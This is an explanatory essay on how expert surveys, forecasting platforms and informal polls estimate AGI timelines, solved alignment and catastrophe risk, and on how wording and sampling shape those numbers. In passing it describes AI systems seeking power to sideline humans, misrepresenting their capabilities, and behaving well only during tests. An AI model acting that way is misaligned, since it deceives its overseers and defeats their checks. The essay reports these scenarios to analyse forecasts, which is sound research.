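# Expert probability estimates for AI alignment milestones and how elicitation shapes them

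## What is being estimated and how a belief becomes a number

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the work people do. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Governments, companies and researchers want to know when AGI will arrive, whether it will be aligned, and how likely a catastrophe is if it is not. They can't measure these things directly, so they ask people who might have a view. Elicitation is the procedure that turns a person's belief into a number, and the number depends on both the belief and the procedure.

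In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave 2033 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not. In April and May, the experts on a broader panel gave 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both years are medians, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. But the safety leaders had in mind machines able to take over more than 90% of jobs, including manual ones, while the panel considered only non-physical work. We can't tell from the medians alone whether the seventeen-year gap reflects a real disagreement about AI, a difference in who answered, or a difference in what they took AGI to be. Both medians may already be out of date, since Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

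### Four quantities

People often conflate the date of AGI with the chances of solved alignment and of catastrophe, which need separate estimates. A forecast of the date is a probability distribution over many years, and 2033 and 2050 are each one point on such a distribution. A forecaster can hold any view about the date and still be confident or doubtful that researchers will have solved alignment by then. The probability of catastrophe given AGI assumes that AGI arrives and concerns what happens next. The unconditional probability of catastrophe also covers futures in which AGI never arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, panelists gave unconditional probabilities that a catastrophe from any source kills more than 10% of the world's population and, separately, that AI directly causes one on that scale.

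The unconditional figure follows from the others by ordinary arithmetic, given a few extra assumptions. Write A for "AGI arrives by 2100", S for "researchers solve alignment by the time it does", and C for "a catastrophe happens by 2100". Then:

P(C given A) = P(S given A) × P(C given A and S) + P(not S given A) × P(C given A and not S)

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

Here are two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben.

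| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 80% | 40% |
| Researchers solve alignment in time, if AGI arrives | 60% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives and alignment is solved | 5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives and alignment is not solved | 30% | 30% |
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives (calculated) | 15% | 29% |
| Catastrophe, if AGI does not arrive | 1% | 1% |
| **Catastrophe by 2100 (calculated)** | **12.2%** | **12.2%** |

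Anna and Ben would write the same number on a survey form, but for different reasons. Anna thinks AGI is probably coming and alignment will probably work out, while Ben doubts that AGI will come and thinks alignment is nearly hopeless. They should also disagree about what to do, because raising the chance of solved alignment by ten percentage points would lower Anna's total by two points and Ben's by only one.

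Multiplying the probability of AGI by the probability of catastrophe given AGI works for one person's beliefs, but can be very misleading when applied to a group's medians. Suppose three people put the probability of AGI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability of catastrophe given AGI at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. So a reader who multiplies the median probability of AGI by some date from one survey by the median conditional risk from another may get a figure that hardly anyone believes.

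### What would count as solving alignment

Of the inputs in the table, the chance that alignment is solved is probably the hardest to ask about, because people mean such different things by it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* with a definition built on two goals. The first is to avoid a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. The second is to gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at essentially every cognitive task. Humanity fails if it loses control, and it solves the problem only if it achieves both goals while building superintelligent agents and becoming able to draw out their main useful abilities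 safely.

Carlsmith also describes outcomes between failing and solving the problem. If nobody builds superintelligent agents, he says humanity has "avoided" the problem. If somebody builds them but can safely use them only for a narrow job such as mathematics research, humanity has "handled" it. Someone who puts 40% on alignment *not* being solved could therefore have in mind a disaster, a world without superintelligent agents, or a world that restricts them to narrow jobs.

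A forecasting question also needs resolution criteria, which are written conditions that let a judge decide what happened. Carlsmith's definition is hard to judge because it depends on intention. If a company's written rules for its AI imply that it should lie about itself when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it, but the people who wrote the rules never considered that case, it is unclear whether they intended the lie. The line between persuading someone and manipulating them is similarly unclear. Carlsmith answers that the flagrant cases are clear and that preventing those would achieve most of the goal. That seems fair for his purposes, but a judge has to rule on the unclear cases as well.

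To judge whether people can draw out an AI's main abilities, someone would also have to know what the AI could do if it tried its hardest. Carlsmith's list of rogue behaviours includes intentionally misrepresenting capabilities and motivations, so a badly misaligned system might pass the tests that a judge would rely on.

Definitions of solved alignment also differ in how long the solution must last. Under Carlsmith's definition, one developer can solve alignment and humanity can still lose control soon afterwards, perhaps because a less careful rival has already let a rogue system loose. He sets aside several stricter standards: a few decades without loss of control, permanent security, the ability to scale safely to the most powerful AI possible, the ability to do so while keeping pace with reckless competitors, and AI that fully shares the values people would hold on reflection. A respondent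 who sees only the words "alignment is solved" has to pick one of these standards, probably without noticing. None of them corresponds neatly to AGI, because Carlsmith is defining success for superintelligence, and a method that controls a roughly human-level system might not work on a much stronger one.

Question writers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about an event that people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AGI by asking its panelists whether more than half of them would one day agree that AGI exists. The drawback is that the forecast is then about the panel's future opinion.

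### Instruments and scores

Most of the published numbers come from four kinds of instrument. A one-off survey collects answers from many specialists once. A forecasting platform keeps a question open for months or years, and anyone can enter a probability and revise it. A tournament gives a recruited group the same questions over a fixed period, usually with rewards for accuracy. The group often includes superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments. A repeated panel questions the same people again, so researchers can distinguish changes of mind from changes in the sample. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute was able to compare the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in 2025 with those the same people gave nine months later.

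Platforms and tournaments typically use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a reward or penalty. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who privately thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%, so they do best by reporting what they believe. But the penalty is applied only when the question resolves, which may take decades for AGI, and after a true catastrophe there may be nobody left to score the forecast.

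The need for checkable criteria also changes what people are forecasting. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, has nearly 2,000 responses to an AGI question with a four-part definition. As of February 2026, forecasters there gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. 80,000 Hours thinks the definition is too strict because it requires general robotic skills, and too loose because it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for the research organisation RAND, argues that concrete criteria narrow the target and so probably make platform dates earlier than survey dates. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott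 Alexander accuses the platforms of constantly gaming their criteria.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander's example is how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash, as opposed to the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win. The panel's 2050 estimate is conditional because experts gave it assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. For anyone who held both median views, the chance of AGI would not reach 50% until some years after 2050.

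### The early model: Müller and Bostrom

Polls on this subject go back at least to 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the questionnaire that became the early model for modern surveys in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they sent it to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They received 170 responses. To avoid loaded terms, they coined "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine,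 assuming no major disruption to science. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Assuming such a machine would exist, respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they put 13% on "on balance bad" and 18% on "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The survey's headline figure of 31% is the sum of these two, so it is conditional on high-level machine intelligence, and more than a third of it comes from outcomes rated bad but not catastrophic.

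The mean for the 50% date was 2081, forty-one years after the median. Answers could range from 2012 to 5000. With about 160 dated answers, changing one from 2040 to 5000 raises the mean by some 18 years and barely moves the median. That is a good reason to prefer the median for skewed answers, but Müller and Bostrom's medians, like their means, exclude anyone who ticked "never". At the 90% mark, that was 28 people, about one respondent in six. Counting "never" as later than any year would have moved the 90% median from 2075 to around the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which would be the same year or later.

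Selection effects are biases that arise when the people who were asked, or who replied, differ from the group they are supposed to represent. The AGI conference participants were a fifth of the people invited but supplied 42% of the responses, because 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. Their median year for an even chance was 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048, 2050 and 2050. The headline year of 2040 is therefore due in large part to this group's high response rate. The conference participants also gave existential catastrophe a 24% probability, compared with 8% from the most cited authors.

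Some sceptics refused on principle to take part. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by email to answer. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates. Müller and Bostrom admit that three answers can't show much. They also say they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

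### What the 2026 review finds

Sarma and colleagues credit expert surveys with large samples and respondents who have first-hand knowledge of the technology, but they list more weaknesses than strengths. One is a "moving horizon": in past collections of predictions, forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, although the data behind this finding are limited. The 2026 panel's date of 2050 fits this pattern, since it is 24 years away, but the safety leaders' date of 2033 is too soon to fit. That could be because the safety leaders have responded to evidence or because they are an unusual group. Sarma and colleagues also warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

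Framing effects are differences in answers to the same underlying question that come from its wording or response format. The main example in Sarma and colleagues' review is a 2023 survey in which the median year for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. But they misreport the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence, using Müller and Bostrom's older one, about most professions and a typical human, instead of the survey's much more demanding one, in which machines outdo people at every task. This makes the gap look like a difference between "most" jobs and all of them, when the puzzle is why the dates for *all tasks* and *all occupations* should be so far apart. They say that language models drafted most of the review's prose and the human team checked it, so its summaries of surveys are best read beside the surveys themselves.

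The most serious weakness that Sarma and colleagues list is the lack of resolved forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many events with known outcomes, but AGI is a single event. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, superforecasters have the reverse problem, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. They rate specific predicted years as low in robustness and the general shift towards earlier dates as high, because surveys, platforms and models all show the shift. The second rating looks generous, since they also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors.

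Short-range forecasts can be scored, which offers a partial check on the forecasters. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had expected slightly too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on 2025's progress as those who expected it later, which weakens the case for placing more trust in people with the earliest AGI dates. Two people can agree on how fast test scores will rise and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to it.

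## Forecasting questions that ask whether alignment will be solved

Very few public forecasts are about alignment itself. AI forecasters mostly give dates for AGI or probabilities of catastrophe, and any views they have about alignment are implicit in those figures. Metaculus has three questions close to the subject. They have attracted far fewer forecasters than the platform's questions about AGI dates, and each depends on a different kind of evidence.

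| Question | What decides the answer | Latest dated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will the control problem be solved before "weak" AGI? | The state of research on the day weak AGI arrives | 1% (December 2024, 211 forecasters) |
| Will OpenAI announce by June 30, 2027 that it has solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment? | A company's statement | 1% (June 2026, 218 forecasters) |
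| What percentage of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient? | Experts' opinions | 19.8% of experts (June 2026, 37 forecasters) |

### The control problem before "weak" AGI

The 1% in the top row is the median forecast on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?*, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 1% to 4%. *AI safety and timelines*, a 2022 Metaculus contest essay, explains that the control problem includes alignment but also other approaches, such as limiting what an AI is able to do. A reliable way to limit an AI would therefore also count, which makes a Yes easier to reach than it would be for alignment alone.

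The timing rule makes a Yes much harder to reach, because the question resolves No even if researchers solve the control problem after the first weak AGI but before the first superintelligence. Metaculus defines weak AGI as a single system that can, among other things, pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a person), reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. A typical college-educated person could do all of this, and a system that could do it might still be far from able to take over most jobs. Someone can therefore forecast 1% and still expect researchers to solve the control problem well before AI becomes dangerous.

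In April 2022 the forecast was 10%, according to the same essay, and the platform's median date for weak AGI was 2037. By October 2024 the forecast was 1% and the median date was April 2028, according to figures listed beside a related question from the user Haifisch. Some of the fall probably comes from the shorter deadline. If forecasters in 2022 thought a solution was equally likely to arrive in each of the 15 years to 2037, their 10% works out to about 0.7% a year, or about 2.4% over the three and a half years that remained in October 2024. This rough calculation treats the AGI date as fixed, but it suggests that most of the drop could have happened without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about alignment research.

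The deadline has since come closer. In October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of September 2027 for weak AGI, with the middle half of the distribution between September 2026 and November 2029. The median for its more demanding AGI question was November 2030, earlier than the 2033 forecasters gave in February.

Metaculus forecasters don't seem to think that an unsolved control problem dooms everyone. In January 2025, 400 of them gave a median chance of 55% that the transition to AI far smarter than people will be positive, assuming such AI will exist. In October 2026, 168 forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%. Different people answered these questions, so the comparison is loose. But anyone who holds all three views must expect that researchers will solve the problem after weak AGI arrives, or that things can go well without a solution.

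The 2022 essay questioned whether a late solution would help, because forecasters then expected superintelligence less than six months after the first AGI. This is less of a concern now. On a similar question in October 2026, the median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 28 months, and forecasters gave a 25% probability to a gap of almost ten years or more.

### An announcement by OpenAI

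In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team whose goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years," as quoted in Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. A Metaculus user, NMorrison (2023), based a question on this goal, asking whether OpenAI will announce success by June 30, 2027. The question opened on July 5, 2023 and should resolve on July 15, 2027. The median forecast was 1% in September 2025, with 215 forecasters, and still 1% in June 2026, with 218.

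A probability of 1% looks reasonable as a forecast of an announcement. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that this "requires more technical work." The company would have to change its position very quickly to declare alignment solved by next June.

But the number says almost nothing about whether AGI will be aligned. Take "aligned" to mean that the first AGI is aligned, and suppose for simplicity that AGI does arrive. Then:

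P(aligned) = P(announcement) × P(aligned given announcement) + P(no announcement) × P(aligned given no announcement)

Suppose two forecasters both enter 1% on Metaculus for the chance that OpenAI makes the announcement, and both would put alignment at 80% if it did. Without an announcement, the first would put alignment at 50% and the second at 5%. Their overall probabilities of alignment are then 50.3% (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5) and 5.75% (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05). Their Metaculus forecasts don't show this difference because the question doesn't cover whether alignment is solved if OpenAI announces nothing, which both consider 99% likely.

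AGI could be aligned without the announcement. Another company might find the solution. OpenAI might find it in 2028, or have one and not want to be held to such a sweeping claim. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, expects developers to improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. If that works, there will be no breakthrough to announce.

OpenAI could also announce a solution and be wrong, and the question would still resolve Yes because it requires only the announcement. The company might interpret "core technical challenges" narrowly, rely on tests of systems weaker than the ones it hopes to align, or be fooled by a system that behaves well only during the tests. A false announcement could make a catastrophe more likely if other developers took it as a reason to speed up.

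OpenAI could make no such announcement and still not admit to failure. In July 2025, traders in one market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, gave a 23% chance that OpenAI will publicly admit, some time after 2027, that it doesn't know how to align a superintelligence safely. For the market to resolve Yes, the company only has to agree that it hasn't solved the problem yet but hopes to do so in some number of years. The two questions cover different periods and this market is small, so the figures can't be combined precisely, but they seem to leave most of the probability on OpenAI saying nothing definite either way.

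Public events of this kind are at least easy to judge. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 64% chance that some leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026, and by June 2026 that part of the question had resolved Yes. This is one of the few resolved forecasts related to alignment. But the question resolves the same way whether a lab without a separate safety team has spread the work among its other teams or stopped doing it.

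### What experts will say in 2029

In the remaining question, Metaculus (2025) asks what percentage of alignment experts will be satisfied with the field's techniques in 2029. This is a metaprediction question, in which people forecast what share of a group will later give a certain answer. The median forecast has moved a lot since the question opened in January 2025.

| Date | Forecasters | Median share of experts | Middle half of the distribution |
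|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 14 | 23.6% | 15.3–34.0% |
| March 2025 | 25 | 29.8% | 17.9–49.7% |
| July 2025 | 33 | 30.6% | 15.8–51.5% |
| September 2025 | 35 | 40.6% | 21.9–54.8% |
| June 2026 | 37 | 19.8% | – |

The median halved between September 2025 and June 2026, although only two more people had joined. In a group this small, a few people changing their minds can move the median by twenty points, so the fall is weak evidence that the outlook for alignment changed.

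The 19.8% is a forecast of the share of experts who will be satisfied with alignment techniques, but it's also easy to misread as the probability that alignment will be solved by 2029. Someone who is sure that exactly a fifth of the experts will be satisfied should enter 20%. That person may well think there is no chance that alignment will be solved by then, because they expect four fifths of the field to find the techniques inadequate.

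The answer will depend heavily on who counts as an expert in 2029. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If others who share his view also leave, a survey of the remaining alignment researchers will find fewer satisfied experts than if they had stayed. Selection could also bias the survey in the other direction if companies mostly hire researchers who believe in the companies' methods.

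Forecasting opinion adds its own errors, since even insiders can misjudge what their colleagues think. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that respondents greatly overestimated how much the alignment community values high intelligence, and underestimated how much it values a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. Those are opinions about people rather than techniques, but there is no obvious reason why outsiders on Metaculus would better predict the field's verdict four years ahead.

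A survey could directly ask experts for the probability that the first AGI will be aligned, or the date by which they expect an aligned one. No large expert survey seems to have done so. The closest questions are about how hard the alignment problem is, or how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI will be.

### Informal polls and the demand for precision

Some online communities have asked more directly. In November 2020, users of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, gave probabilities for a list of questions about AGI, which the organisers defined as a unified system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. One question was whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, if everyone working on alignment continued. Another was whether it would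 do so if they all stopped immediately.

The gap between a person's two answers shows how much they expect that community to achieve. One participant gave 53% and 93%, which implies that alignment researchers would prevent about 43% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen (40 points out of 93). A critic found this hard to justify because the 93% left only a 7% chance that things would turn out well for any other reason, such as the companies' own engineers fixing the problem or the danger having been exaggerated. In the same discussion, somebody realised they had answered the second question as if *nobody* would care about safety and lowered their estimate, so at least part of the apparent confidence in the community came from a misreading.

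Participants also found that their answers were inconsistent. The list included the chance of catastrophe overall, the chance of catastrophe with and without a gradual speed-up in economic growth, and the chance of that speed-up. Any three of these determine the fourth. One person's instinctive estimate for catastrophe without the speed-up was 41%, but their other three answers implied 47.6%. They entered the calculated figure, and another commenter pointed out that they should have reconsidered all four answers, since this question only happened to come last.

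In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward of the research group CaML posted *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* to learn where people in the field disagree. It lists seven statements for readers to agree or disagree with on a percentage scale. One is that robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. Another is that partly aligned AI systems are likely to be stable under reflection, which Tidmarsh explained to mean that they wouldn't change their own values much. The list does not include the statement that alignment will be solved.

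Respondents soon questioned the wording. Dawn Drescher pointed out that some people use "alignment" for a sophisticated theoretical property that nobody knows how to achieve, and others for an AI that acts roughly like a well-intentioned person. Tidmarsh replied that "robust alignment" was deliberately vague so that respondents could use their own views of how hard it is. Max Clarke thought "partially aligned" had no meaning in that sentence, and Tidmarsh told him that 100% disagreement was then the right vote. The total for that statement therefore combines votes from people who expect such systems to change their values and people who don't believe such systems can exist.

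For a second round of polls, the organisers first put the questions to a panel of 15 people they described as alignment researchers. They also added footnotes defining some of the terms, but one invited respondent still declined to answer, saying he needed much more detail to give a probability. He said that, depending on the definition, AGI might already exist or might never exist, and his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. He suggested clarifying the questions until they were fit for Metaculus. An organiser agreed that the right degree of detail mattered but said that more detail might make the polls less accessible.

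The complaint is fair, and it would be a mistake to treat such polls as forecasts. But the proposed fix has its own drawback, because NMorrison's question about OpenAI became precise enough for Metaculus by asking about a press statement instead of alignment. The vague polls are at least about alignment, and respondents' comments often show how they interpreted the wording, which a percentage on Metaculus does not.

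### Whether alignment is going well

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer, the new figure holds even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Dalrymple says that current models are more aligned than he expected. He is also optimistic about scalable oversight, in which people use weaker but trusted models to help supervise stronger ones.

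Garriga-Alonso bases his case partly on how developers now build AI. In 2019, prominent researchers were debating whether anyone could ever get an AI to understand human values. The leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, like the program that mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. Today's language models start by learning from human writing, and he thinks this leaves them understanding human values fairly well. He also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. That would not be true if one new model could suddenly give its owner, or itself, a decisive advantage over everyone else, but he considers this implausible because new models require so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far come in a smooth progression. Opinion on this point may have shifted, since 115 predictions in the LessWrong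 exercise gave a combined 62% chance that a single AGI or AGI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The other side accepts much of this but doesn't think it settles the matter. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but that a lot will start to fail once models are far beyond human ability.

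Taking the midpoints of his two ranges, Dalrymple's estimate fell from 45% to 6.5%, which lowers the odds from about 0.82 to about 0.07, a factor of twelve. If he moved purely because of new evidence, that evidence should be about twelve times as likely in a world where AI spares humanity as in one where it doesn't. But if Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt are right about where the difficulty lies, we'd expect to see fairly well-behaved models at this stage in both worlds, and the evidence justifies a much smaller update. It still justifies some, because people who feared that AI would never grasp human values made a prediction that failed. The remaining fear is mostly about the fact that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too.

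*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes a similar argument about inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goals its developers meant to instil in training. Its author thinks researchers have now seen this problem in real models, but have not yet encountered the things expected to make it hard. In early 2024 the author gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretrained models would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment, and a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning (training by reward) would cause it by accidentally favouring a misaligned character among the many a pretrained model can imitate. The author also worried that rewarding models for results on long real-world tasks would select for misaligned agents. This kind of training matters more as developers build systems to work alone for days, so good behaviour in chatbots is weak evidence about its effects.

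*How hard a problem is alignment* gives another pessimistic estimate, this time of progress instead of risk. It guesses that the work is 10–20% done and not on track to finish before superintelligence, and calls for the field to more than double its growth rate. Such a percentage is hard to interpret when nobody knows how much work there is. The piece acknowledges this, and suggests that uncertainty about the true difficulty explains much of the spread in expert opinion.

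The probabilities people quote in this dispute are also less comparable than they look. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Greenblatt has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Dalrymple's new figure of 5–8% is almost the same, but it allows for no further progress on alignment.

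Stuart Russell, a computer science professor and longtime advocate of AI safety, holds a view closer to Greenblatt's. He thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, since they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the standards for risks such as nuclear accidents. For both men, forecasting whether alignment will be solved largely means forecasting how hard governments and companies will try.

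## The AI Impacts survey on timing: tasks against occupations

The date when advanced AI arrives determines how long researchers have to work on alignment. Some of the most widely cited forecasts of that date come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The main account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025.

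In 2023, the respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so a good part of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were asked.

### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022 the organisers wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%. For 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to reach everyone who had published in any of the six venues in the previous year. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

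Grace and colleagues offered respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Their invitation described the survey only as being about the future of AI progress, so people with strong views on AI risk had no obvious reason to reply more often than others. They also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents using public information. People in industry, women and highly cited researchers were under-represented by 30–40%, but few of the traits they checked were associated with different answers. The main exception was that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the rest, and they were only 84% as likely as average to reply. By a rough calculation, correcting for this would make the overall forecast less than a year earlier. On the traits that could be checked, selection is therefore a smaller problem here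 than it was for Müller and Bostrom.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when such machines would arrive, so enthusiasts don't dominate the sample. But this also means that most respondents probably came up with a date more or less on the spot, so the question's wording could have affected their answers a lot.

To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each question to a random subset of respondents, and often gave different subsets different versions of a question, including the questions about human extinction. Random subsets should hold the same beliefs on average, so a large difference between the answers to two versions comes from the wording. The survey can therefore be used to measure how elicitation affects answers as well as what respondents believe.

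Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran a fourth round in 2024. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results should be out soon, and in October 2025 Grace called them "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. More than a year later, they don't seem to have been published. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but it reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so its dates don't belong in the same series. The latest published dates are therefore three years old and reflect researchers' views from about a year after ChatGPT's launch.

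The 2023 round is also no longer the largest survey of AI researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, so its larger sample is not necessarily more representative.

### Every task and every occupation

The survey's term for the first event is high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The second event is full automation of labor, which happens "when all occupations are fully automatable." An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

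| Year by which the group gave this chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% for every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% for all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% for all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do each task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than a surgeon can, not much is left for the surgeon to do. Holding the tasks together may be a skill of its own, but it is also a task, so the definition covers it under "every task". Automating every occupation less strongly implies automating every task, because people also do things that belong to no occupation, so if anything, full automation of labor should come first.

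The respondents' answers are therefore inconsistent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the group's probability for all occupations doesn't reach 20% until 2051. Its probability for every task is 50% in 2047. Taken literally, the group gave at least a 30% chance that in 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people but will still be unable to do some occupation.

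Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. It could be a pure framing effect, or respondents might not think of the two events as closely connected. The questions also differed in more than their definitions.

One difference is that only the respondents who dated high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who dated full automation of labor may therefore have allowed for wars or an economic collapse. But this would explain the gap only if they thought such a disruption very likely. The group's probability by 2051 is 20% for all occupations and above 50% for every task. If disruption were the only reason for the difference, respondents must have seen a more than 60% chance that it would prevent full automation by then.

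Their other answers make this implausible. The same respondents estimated when individual occupations would be automated, again without the instruction. Those who gave probabilities for set years put a median probability of 50% on machines being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, and 90% by 2073. People who expected science to stall by mid-century would hardly have given a so much higher probability for 2073 than for 2043.

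Question order is a more plausible explanation. Before estimating a date for full automation of labor, respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and given a date for it. A respondent who had just answered 2150 for mathematicians could not consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. The jobs people named were most often in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many respondents were thinking of work much like their own. The other group answered without being asked to think of the hardest task.

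The dates for single jobs point the same way. In 2023 the 50% dates for surgeons and for AI researchers were later than the date for every task, although each of these jobs consists of tasks. The date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which was on the survey's own list of tasks, was also later. About 250 people dated each task on the list, so a small difference there could be noise, but the pattern suggests that respondents don't take "every task" literally. They probably picture a broad range of ordinary tasks, while people who have just thought of a particular hard job picture that job.

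If so, 2047 is closer to a date for when machines could do most tasks, and 2116 is closer to what both definitions literally require. But 2116 isn't necessarily the better forecast, because concentrating on the hardest job may lead people to overestimate how long it will take to automate, and most groups of forecasters have underestimated recent progress. Grace and colleagues estimated the date in a third way, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance during their time in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for all occupations. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

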